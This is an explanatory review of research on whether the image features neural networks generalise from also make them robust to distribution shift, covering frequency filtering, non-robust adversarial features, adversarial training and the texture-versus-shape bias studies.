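# Whether the features a network generalises from also make it robust to distribution shift

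## What the question asks: features, generalisation and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Since about 2012, nearly all good classifiers have been neural networks, which are layered functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on a large collection of labelled images until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. The trained network does well on new images from the same source, but often does worse when the images change in style, quality or origin, such as sketches instead of photographs, scenes obscured by snow, or X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training scans.

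In-distribution generalisation is accuracy on new images from the same source as the training images. Out-of-distribution robustness is how well that accuracy holds up when the images change in a specified way. Since about 2017, experimenters have been trying to find out whether both depend on the same features of the image. If they do, making a network more accurate also makes it more robust; otherwise, a network can get the top score on a benchmark by using cues that disappear when the camera changes.

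A feature is a property of the input, or a function computed from it, that carries information about the label, such as the outline of a cat, the grain of its fur or the colour of the sofa underneath. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) for problems with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and call it useful if the product y·f(x) is positive on average. A feature can meet this definition even if a person couldn't notice it.

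### Accuracy under P and under Q

Write P for the distribution that the training examples come from, each example being an image x with its label y. The accuracy of a classifier C under P is its chance of labelling a fresh example correctly:

acc(C, P) = Pr[C(x) = y], for (x, y) drawn from P.

Researchers don't have access to P itself, so they estimate this number on a test set, a batch of images from the same source that were not used in training. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues calculated in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval is at most about one percentage point either way. A fall of ten points between two test sets of that size is therefore too large to be explained by chance in which images were sampled.

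Under a distribution shift, the test images come from another distribution Q, and the quantity of interest becomes acc(C, Q). The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the right label for any given image stays the same. For example, the test set may contain drawings of cats instead of photos, but the right label is still "cat". Under semantic shift, the relation between images and labels changes too, for instance because new classes appear. Research on features and robustness is almost entirely about covariate shift.

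Even if the correct label for each image stays fixed, individual features can become unreliable predictors of it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of cows, which are usually photographed on grass. Grass therefore predicts "cow" in the training data, and a network that relies on it fails when the cow is standing on a beach. The correct label is still "cow", but the link between grass and cows has changed. Grass is a spurious feature here, meaning that it predicts the label in training without determining it.

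It is tempting to rank classifiers by acc(C, Q) and call the winner the most robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give a pair of imaginary models that shows the trouble. One falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, the other from 90% to 76%. The model that ends at 76% is more accurate on the shifted images, but it has lost 14 points where its rival lost 5, and its small lead could come entirely from having been better to begin with. They therefore define effective robustness as

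ρ(C) = acc(C, Q) − β(acc(C, P)),

where β is a trend line fitted to ordinary models. It gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model's standard accuracy. A model on the line scores zero, however accurate it is.

### In the data, in the network, in the prediction

"The network's features" can mean features present in the data, features the network encodes internally, or features that determine its predictions. Switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

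Geirhos and colleagues built a toy case that separates the features present in the data from the feature a network uses to predict. A small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the stars were also bigger. At least three features could therefore solve the task: shape, number of white pixels, and location. The network learned location. It did very well on new images with the same layout, and no test on such images could have distinguished it from a network that had learned shape. When the experimenters moved the objects, its accuracy fell to chance.

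A network encodes a feature if someone can recover that feature from its activations, the numbers that its inner layers produce for an image. The standard test freezes the network and trains a small separate classifier, called a decoder or probe, to read the feature off one layer. This requirement is easy to meet. *Use and usability* (2026) sorts the meanings of "representation" across philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, and its loosest level includes any internal state that carries information about something, whether or not the information influences behaviour.

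Being able to decode a feature from a network doesn't show that the network's output depends on it. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used images of large letters made from small copies of another letter, so that the large letter served as the shape and the small one as the texture. It tested AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with random weights and no training. A decoder on the last convolutional layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing, even though an untrained network makes no useful predictions.

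Finding out what the output depends on requires intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as they should. Work on image features commonly uses two similar measurements. Reliance is how much accuracy falls when a feature is removed or weakened. Preference is which feature decides the prediction when two features point to different classes. The best-known measure of preference is shape bias, which is tested on images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. It is the share of predictions that match the shape, out of all those that match either the shape or the texture.

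### What the answer could look like

The same features might help a network both generalise and stay robust to distribution shift. A network can recognise a cat by its outline in a drawing as well as in a photograph, so getting better at recognising outlines would improve its accuracy on both.

Accuracy might instead come largely from features that a shift destroys. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, suggest that perhaps the simplest explanation for fragile networks is that there is no reason for them to be robust, since any correlation in the data helps them classify test images from the same source. They cite an extreme case, a set of handwritten digits altered so that the position of a single pixel reveals the label. A network trained on it does poorly once that pixel is removed.

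The overlap could also be partial and depend on the shift. For example, fine fur texture might remain useful for recognising an animal in photos from another country but not in blurred photos. The question would then need a separate answer for each kind of shift.

Some of the features that networks use may serve neither generalisation nor robustness well. Geirhos and colleagues include in their taxonomy overfitting features, which fit the training images but fail even on new images from the same source. Hermann and Lampinen found cases in which an easy but weakly predictive feature suppressed a harder, more predictive one, so the network relied on the less predictive feature even before any distribution shift.

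### Three cues and two shifts

These possibilities can coexist in one classifier. Suppose, for example, that there are two classes and three cues. Texture points to the right class 95% of the time, shape 90% and colour 80%, and their errors are independent given the true class.

The best way to combine such cues is to weight each by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the cue is right. That gives texture a weight of 2.94, shape 2.20 and colour 1.39. Texture has the largest weight, but shape and colour together come to 3.58, so no cue outweighs the other two. The best combination here is therefore equivalent to a majority vote, which is correct whenever at least two cues are.

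The same rule is now applied under two distribution shifts. In the first, texture is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. In the second, texture is unchanged but shape drops to 60%. Each entry in the upper part of the table is the product of three probabilities. For example, "only colour wrong" under P is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.171.

| | Training distribution P | Texture at 50% | Shape at 60% |
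|---|---|---|---|
| All three cues right | 0.684 | 0.360 | 0.456 |
| Only colour wrong | 0.171 | 0.090 | 0.114 |
| Only shape wrong | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.304 |
| Only texture wrong | 0.036 | 0.360 | 0.024 |
| **Combination (sum)** | **96.7%** | **85.0%** | **89.8%** |
| Texture alone | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Shape alone | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Colour alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Whether shape is the robust feature depends on the shift. If texture falls to 50%, a classifier that used only shape would beat the combination by five points, but if shape falls to 60%, using shape alone is the worst choice in the table. The combination suffers under both shifts because it keeps the weights that suited P. With texture at 50%, the log-odds of texture are zero, so the best rule would ignore it and follow shape. With shape at 60%, the weight of shape should fall to 0.41. Texture would then outweigh the other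 two cues combined and should decide alone.

Colour loses no accuracy under either shift, so it is perfectly robust if robustness is measured by the drop in accuracy. But it is less accurate than the combination in every column. Calling a feature "robust" therefore means little without specifying the shift and whether robustness is measured by the accuracy that remains or the accuracy lost.

Reliance on a cue differs from preference for it, as the same example shows. When a coin flip replaces one cue at a time, the combination loses 11.7 points without texture, 9.2 without shape and 4.2 without colour, so it relies on shape nearly as much as on texture. But when colour is removed and texture and shape disagree, the classifier always follows texture, 2.94 against 2.20, so its shape bias is zero. Fog or blur will damage several real cues at once, and the errors of real cues are not independent,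 but nothing in the arithmetic suggests that these complications would close the gap between the two measurements.

### Spatial frequency

Texture and shape are hard to isolate in a real photograph. Spatial frequency, how fast brightness varies across an image, is easier to isolate because it has an exact definition.

If four pixels in a row all have brightness 5, adding 1 to each gives 6, 6, 6, 6. This change has the lowest possible frequency because it is constant along the row. Alternately adding and subtracting 1 gives 6, 4, 6, 4, a change at the highest frequency that four pixels can represent. Both changes alter each pixel by 1, but a slight blur that averages each pixel with its neighbour removes the alternating change and preserves the constant one.

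Any row of four pixels is a sum of such patterns. The row 9, 5, 3, 3 consists of

- a constant 5,
- a slow wave across the row, 3, 1, −3, −1,
- the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1.

The Fourier transform finds these parts. It works the same way on a two-dimensional image, where the waves run in every direction. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies. Without the alternating part, the row becomes 8, 6, 2, 4, which preserves the coarse layout. A high-pass filter keeps only the high frequencies, here 1, −1, 1, −1, which contain fine detail but no overall brightness. Yin and colleagues filter whole images by setting every Fourier component outside a chosen square to zero and transforming back. A wider square keeps more components.

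Low and high frequencies correspond only roughly to shape and texture, although they are often treated as equivalent. A crisp outline is a sudden jump in brightness, so it needs high frequencies, while the broad stripes of a zebra are texture but have fairly low frequencies.

### Augmentation and attack

Data augmentation is one of two training methods that come up often in this literature because they change which features a network uses. It randomly flips, crops, repaints or adds noise to the training images but keeps their labels. Researchers hope the network will then stop responding to whatever these changes disturb. However, Modas (2022) notes in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that training on rotations of up to ten degrees may not be enough for a network to handle larger ones.

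Adversarial training is a form of data augmentation that uses adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often invisible, that an attacker computes for a particular network to raise its error as much as possible within a size limit, such as moving no pixel by more than 4/255 of the brightness range. Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a penalty for wrong answers) on the unaltered images, while adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that the attacker could cause on each image.

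Adversarial robustness is accuracy under such attacks, which differs from robustness to distribution shift. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to corruptions such as snow or blur as average accuracy over damage that doesn't depend on the classifier, and adversarial robustness as worst-case accuracy over small changes tailored to the classifier.

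The word "robust" hides the difference between resisting attacks and holding up under distribution shift. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature robust if it stays correlated with the label under the worst perturbation the attacker is allowed to make, and this definition doesn't involve a second distribution Q. Also, not every successful attack reveals something about features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that add or remove such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

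In practice, a network can be more robust in one of these senses and less robust in the other. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one on photographs and on artistic depictions of the same 200 classes. The standard network's accuracy fell from 92.1% on the photographs to 36.1% on the artistic depictions. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell less, from 74.9% to 31.4%, but was lower on both sets. This is a milder version of the pattern in the colour-cue example above.

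### The test sets

Nearly all the evidence comes from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and from test sets that other researchers built to differ from it. Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if they are altered versions of existing images.

ImageNet-v2 is the mildest natural shift. Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure to get 10,000 new photographs, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. ImageNet-A, introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), has 7,500 ordinary photographs in 200 classes, selected because a standard 50-layer network, ResNet-50, gets them wrong. People get about 90% of them right. ImageNet-R, used in the comparison above, has 30,000 artistic renditions, such as paintings, toys, embroidery and tattoos. The original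 ImageNet annotators had instructions to leave such images out. ImageNet-Sketch, introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.

Two of the sets are synthetic. ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 common corruptions, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. Stylized-ImageNet renders the photographs in the styles of artworks, preserving shape but replacing the original texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to train networks to rely less on texture.

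## Accurate predictions from signals people cannot see, 2017 to 2020

By 2017, neural networks matched or beat people on some image benchmarks, yet adversarial perturbations could make them fail. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, suggested that both results could come from superficial patterns in pixel values, many of which are shared by training and test photographs from the same source. A network that learned those patterns could do well on the test set without learning anything like the concept of a frog, and it would fail when the patterns changed.

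Testing this idea meant changing the patterns while keeping the objects recognisable. Jo and Bengio did it with Fourier filters on two datasets of 32-by-32-pixel colour images: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", and SVHN, which has digits from photographs of house numbers. They made two filtered copies of each. The low-pass copy of CIFAR-10 kept a little over a third of the Fourier components. The randomly filtered copy lacked about a tenth of the components, the same tenth in every image. They then trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on all of them. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10:

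| Trained on | Original test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-pass | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three versions | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

The largest gap was 28 points, for the network trained on randomly filtered images and tested on low-pass filtered ones. A 92-layer network had almost the same gap, so depth didn't help. No gap on the house-number images exceeded eight points.

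Jo and Bengio took the gaps as evidence that networks learn surface patterns. The low-pass column also suggests that a network can rely heavily on a feature that the task barely requires. Removing the high frequencies raised the ordinary network's error by 18 points, from 5.22% to 23.37%. A network trained without them had an error of 7.07% on the same low-pass images, only about two points above the ordinary network's error on unfiltered images.

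Training on all three versions closed most of the gap. Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network any concepts, and compared it to adversarial training, which doesn't protect against attacks in general. They also didn't measure human accuracy, and their evidence that the filtered objects stay recognisable was a set of sample images.

### Blobs of colour and nearly invisible detail

In 2019, Yin and colleagues filtered images much more aggressively, before studying which frequencies different kinds of image damage affect. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on low-pass images that look like simple blobs of colour. The networks still picked the right class out of 1,000 for more than 30% of the images, where guessing would get 0.1%. With severe high-pass filtering, networks reached about 50%, using detail so faint that Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values to make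 it visible in a figure.

The networks were trained and tested on the same kind of filtered images, so these numbers measure how much information each frequency band contains about the class, not how much an ordinary network relies on that band.

Fine detail in natural images is faint because power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a frequency ten times higher has about a hundredth of the power. This faintness makes fine detail hard for people to see and easy for noise to drown out. White noise has equal power at every frequency, so noise with 1% of the image's power at a low frequency has about as much power as the image itself at a frequency ten times higher. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2024) connects this fall in power to fragility, and reports that the ratio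 of image power to perturbation power drops steeply as frequency rises for several kinds of noise and attack.

### Predictions that follow the fine detail

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary 18-layer network on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images, then split each test image into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part. To do this, they used the Fourier transform, which arranges an image's components on a grid with the lowest frequency at the centre. They assigned components within a radius r of the centre to the low-frequency part and all others to the high-frequency part, then transformed each set back into an image.

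With r = 12, the low-frequency image looks almost identical to the original and the high-frequency image looks nearly black, so a person would classify the low-frequency image correctly and the high-frequency image incorrectly. For eight published photographs, including a frog, a ship and a cat, the network classified the original and the high-frequency image correctly but got the low-frequency image wrong.

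It is also unusual, since Wang (2020), in a blog post with the same title, put the number of such images at about 600, or 6% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Wang argued only that ordinary training gives a network no incentive to stick to low frequencies, and disclaimed the stronger reading that networks tend towards high ones.

Wang and colleagues drew a formal conclusion from such cases. Suppose a network classifies an image x correctly but gives a different answer for its low-frequency part, which a person would label the same way. An attacker allowed to change x by at least the distance between the two images can substitute the low-frequency part, so the network can't be both accurate on x and robust to changes of that size. The argument is correct, but deleting every frequency above the cutoff may change the image far more than attackers usually need to, so the result doesn't explain why tiny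 perturbations work.

The team also studied the order in which networks learn. They trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and tracked accuracy on low-pass copies of the training images. After one pass through the data, the network with correct labels classified about 40% of the most heavily filtered copies correctly (r = 4, which keeps about 5% of the components). The network with shuffled labels learned almost nothing that worked on those copies, and needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy. Wang and colleagues concluded that a network with real labels learns coarse patterns first, because they reduce the error fastest, and fine detail later.

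To check that explanation, they trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of each image, then tested them on the original images. Accuracy was between 61.7% and 77.1% for networks trained on low frequencies, depending on the cutoff, and between 9.2% and 20.0% for those trained on high frequencies. Guessing gives 10%. They took this to mean that low frequencies generalise much better.

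I would be wary of that comparison if the test were meant to be in-distribution, because it isn't.

The original images contain strong low-frequency content that was absent from the high-frequency networks' training data, so testing on those images was a severe distribution shift for these networks and a mild one for the low-frequency networks. When Yin and colleagues tested the high-frequency networks on high-pass images, they classified half of ImageNet correctly.

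Wang and colleagues also looked for a link between high frequencies and adversarial vulnerability. In adversarially trained networks, the first-layer filters tend to be smooth (neighbouring weights have similar values), and smooth filters respond little to high frequencies. Smoothing an ordinary network's filters by hand raised its accuracy under a standard attack from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 85.6% to 63.1%. The adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack. High frequencies are therefore only one source of adversarial vulnerability, as Wang and colleagues also concluded.

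### Useful features that an attacker can flip

Ilyas and colleagues had taken a different approach in 2019. They classified features by what an attacker can do to them, whatever their frequency. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it stays useful after the worst change δ that the attacker may make to each image:

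E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ = 0.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both accurate and fragile. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and every pixel is brighter by 0.02 on average in one class and darker by 0.02 in the other, under random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A viewer could not tell the class from any single pixel. But the sum of all the pixels averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.04 against the true class reverses the average, so the sign is right only 2.3% of the time. If a single pixel averaged +2 or −2 instead, it would be just as accurate, but the same shift would lower its accuracy only to 97.5%.

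Standard training rewards robust and non-robust features only for how well they predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks learn useful but non-robust features from the data, and they built two kinds of training set to test this.

### A training set with mostly robust features

The aim of the first construction was to keep the features that a robust network uses and make all others useless. For CIFAR-10, it went as follows:

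1. Train a 50-layer network adversarially. The attacker may change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, which is about 0.9% of the brightness range per colour value if spread evenly.
2. Take a training image x with its label, and record the activations of the network's last layer before the output.
3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, and adjust its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produces nearly the same activations as x.
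4. Give the adjusted image the label of x, and repeat for the whole training set.

Any feature that the robust network ignores should still come from the randomly chosen starting image, so it has no relation to the new label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. They then trained new networks in the standard way, without any attacks, and tested them on the original test images:

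| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training produced a fairly robust network when the data contained mostly robust features, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method. This network was still much less robust than the one used to rebuild the images, with 21.85% accuracy under the larger attack compared with 70.90%. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture, which suggests that the rebuilt images do not simply encode the weights of the network that produced them.

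### A training set that looks mislabelled

The second construction did the reverse, leaving non-robust features as the only ones that could help on the test set:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class.
3. Perturb the image slightly, again by a distance of at most 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class, and train a new network on these pairs.

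To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "ship". Yet when the target classes were chosen at random, a network trained on this set correctly classified 63.3% of the original, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues also made a harder version, in which the target was always the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog", for example. Here the visible shape of a dog does predict the training label, but a network that learned this rule would call every dog in the test set a frog. The network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, so it had learned non-robust features even though robust ones were available and predictive.

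They repeated both versions on part of ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes, and got 87.9% and 64.4%. These figures are less impressive than they look because 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups are dogs. If each original class supplies equally many test images, a program that always answers "dog" would score 58%. The CIFAR-10 result is easier to interpret because its classes are equal in size.

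If different networks learn the same non-robust features, that could also explain why an attack computed for one often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class dataset and found that transferred attacks more often fooled those with higher test accuracy.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on this work in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations also add a little robust information about the target class. Some leaks into the random-target dataset, and a network can get a little test accuracy from it. Leakage is a much weaker explanation for the results from the next-class dataset, where the robust features mostly point to the wrong answer.

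A second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), addressed the definitions. Adding a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though only its robust part is predictive. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow this. They replied that the relabelling experiments show that not all useful, non-robust features are of this kind, because a network trained on such features would not have generalised to the original test set.

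Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and don't teach a new network anything that generalises. These adversarial bugs don't rely on any useful feature of the data. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that such bugs exist and credited the comments with refining their understanding. They had claimed that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, and a network that uses those features stays vulnerable even if there are other sources.

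People may not be blind to these signals. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. But guessing a computer's answer from a list is a different task from recognising an object, so the result doesn't show that people use such signals in ordinary vision.

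In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how generally useful non-robust features are. They tested these features in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. Features that had worked well in supervised classification were of little use there, while robust features transferred well. Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This narrows the 2019 result but does not overturn it, because the features still predict labels on new images.

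### Whether networks need these features

The relabelling experiments prove that non-robust features exist and can predict the labels of new images on their own, but not that a network needs them for high accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile one.

The obvious test is to remove the non-robust features and measure how much accuracy falls. Researchers usually use adversarial training for this, and there is some evidence that it does remove such features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained a tiny network to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Thirty of the features were strong and 70 were faint. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint ones in all four settings tested,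 including two in which standard training dropped none. But the network had no labels to predict, and Elimadi had made the features non-robust simply by making them faint.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the test on five sets of small medical images. They first repeated the random-target construction. Networks with only non-robust features to learn from reached 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. They then compared standard with adversarial training, on ordinary test images and on images with corruptions such as noise, blur and changes in contrast. The table gives the results for tissue slides and retinal scans, as accuracy averaged over classes:

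| | Tissue, ordinary | Tissue, corrupted | Retina, ordinary | Retina, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.55% | 24.89% | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Adversarial training | 76.08% | 45.78% | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points. On most of them, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. That fits the view that non-robust features help in distribution and hurt under shift. The exception was the pneumonia X-rays, where adversarial training didn't give the best accuracy on corrupted images and the network with only non-robust features still did well on them. A feature that an attacker can flip may therefore still be useful for classifying images with ordinary corruption.

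Some of the 2 to 12 points of lost accuracy could also have causes other than removing non-robust features, because adversarial training changes the whole learning problem and Ilyas and colleagues expect it to need more data. Mouton and colleagues note that they tested only artificial corruptions, and that training on suitably altered images might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

Evidence from frequency filtering is also mixed. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), includes an experiment that Luo and colleagues first published in 2024. They trained an 18-layer network on three versions of STL10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. One version was complete, one kept only the low frequencies of each image, and one kept only the high frequencies. They replaced the missing frequencies with those of a randomly chosen training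 image, so that the band was present but uninformative.

The network trained on low frequencies and the one trained on high frequencies both reached high accuracy on their training images. The high-frequency network did poorly on validation images, though these had the same style and source as the training images. The low-frequency network generalised better and was more robust to added noise.

This seems to conflict with the 50% accuracy that Yin and colleagues got from high frequencies on ImageNet, but two differences between the experiments could explain it. Yin and colleagues deleted the low frequencies, whereas the STL10 networks had to ignore strong low frequencies from an unrelated photograph. STL10 also has only 5,000 labelled training images, compared with 1.2 million in ImageNet, so a network can much more easily memorise fine detail that doesn't recur in new images.

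## The texture hypothesis, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 and 2019, several groups proposed that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or elephant skin, whereas people go by shape. This texture hypothesis was easier to picture than explanations based on high frequencies or non-robust features, and it seemed to explain both high accuracy on ordinary photographs and failure under distribution shift. For example, a network might recognise a cat in a photograph by its fur but miss a cartoon cat drawn without fur.

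The hypothesis contradicted the usual account of these networks, in which early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise whole objects. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) had given that account some support. It found that networks trained only on photographs became sensitive to very small differences in shape and predicted human judgements of shape better than most earlier models.

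### Classifying from small patches

One way to find out whether a task requires global shape is to build a network that can't use it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions. Each output of the top layer then depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The resulting network, BagNet, classifies an image in three steps:

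1. It computes 2,048 features from each patch.
2. A linear classifier turns the features of each patch into a score for every class.
3. It averages the scores over all patches and picks the class with the highest average.

The average doesn't depend on where the patches are. Brendel and Bethge note that five loose wheels would therefore give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

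The images are 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the area. Even so, the right class was among BagNet's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet test images. With 17-pixel patches, this top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 92.9%.

Some of the features behind these scores would be useless outside ImageNet. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for photos. Brendel and Bethge argued that networks don't have to learn anything beyond local features to solve ImageNet, and that this might be why they fail on cartoon-like images.

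BagNet shows that local features are enough for high accuracy, but ordinary networks might still use global shape. To check, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that roughly preserves local image statistics but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16, a 16-layer network, still classified 79.4% of the scrambled images correctly, compared with 90.1% of the originals, while people found the scrambled images much harder. The evidence that deeper networks rely on local features is weaker. The effect of masking one part of an image depended more on the other parts in these networks, and the scrambling algorithm doesn't work with ResNets.

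Local features also include more than texture. The most informative patches for flamingos showed their beaks, and a beak is a small shape.

### An elephant-skinned cat

Geirhos and Michaelis, whose team created Stylized-ImageNet, wanted to compare texture and shape directly. They first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and edge drawings, which people recognised much better than networks did. However, the networks might have failed because these images looked nothing like the training photographs.

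The next experiment therefore kept both cues and made them conflict. The team collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and knife. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were mostly skin or fur, and the textures for manufactured objects showed many copies of the object side by side, such as a crowd of bottles. The team kept only images that all four tested networks classified correctly.

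They combined the images by style transfer, which uses the activations of a trained network to separate an image's content from its style. Let F_i(p) be the activation of filter i at position p in one layer. Style transfer summarises the texture image by the numbers

G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p)·F_j(p),

which measure how strongly filters i and j respond together. The sum runs over all positions, so G keeps no record of where the responses occurred. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its G is close to that of the texture image, and its activations in a deeper layer are close to those of the object photograph. A cat and a patch of elephant skin produce a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave that image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

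The team made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of shape and texture categories, 1,280 in total. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture categories were the same, because these contained no conflict.

Ten people classified the images. In each trial, a participant saw a fixation square, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then visual noise for another 200. (The image duration is 200 milliseconds in the appendix but 300 in the main text.) The noise was meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, since the networks have no feedback connections. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The neutral instructions told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the team mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories.

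### Calculating shape bias

If n_s is the number of predictions that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Here are eight invented predictions by one network:

| Shape | Texture | Prediction | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Elephant | Elephant | Texture |
| Car | Clock | Clock | Texture |
| Bear | Bottle | Bear | Shape |
| Knife | Bird | Bird | Texture |
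| Boat | Oven | Oven | Texture |
| Chair | Dog | Cat | Neither |
| Dog | Keyboard | Truck | Neither |
| Bicycle | Bicycle | Bicycle | Left out |

One prediction matches the shape and four match the texture, so the shape bias is 1/5. If the network gets worse at recognising textures and classifies the clock, bird and oven images as "truck", only one texture match remains and the shape bias rises to 1/2, although the network recognises no more shapes than before. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, where a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

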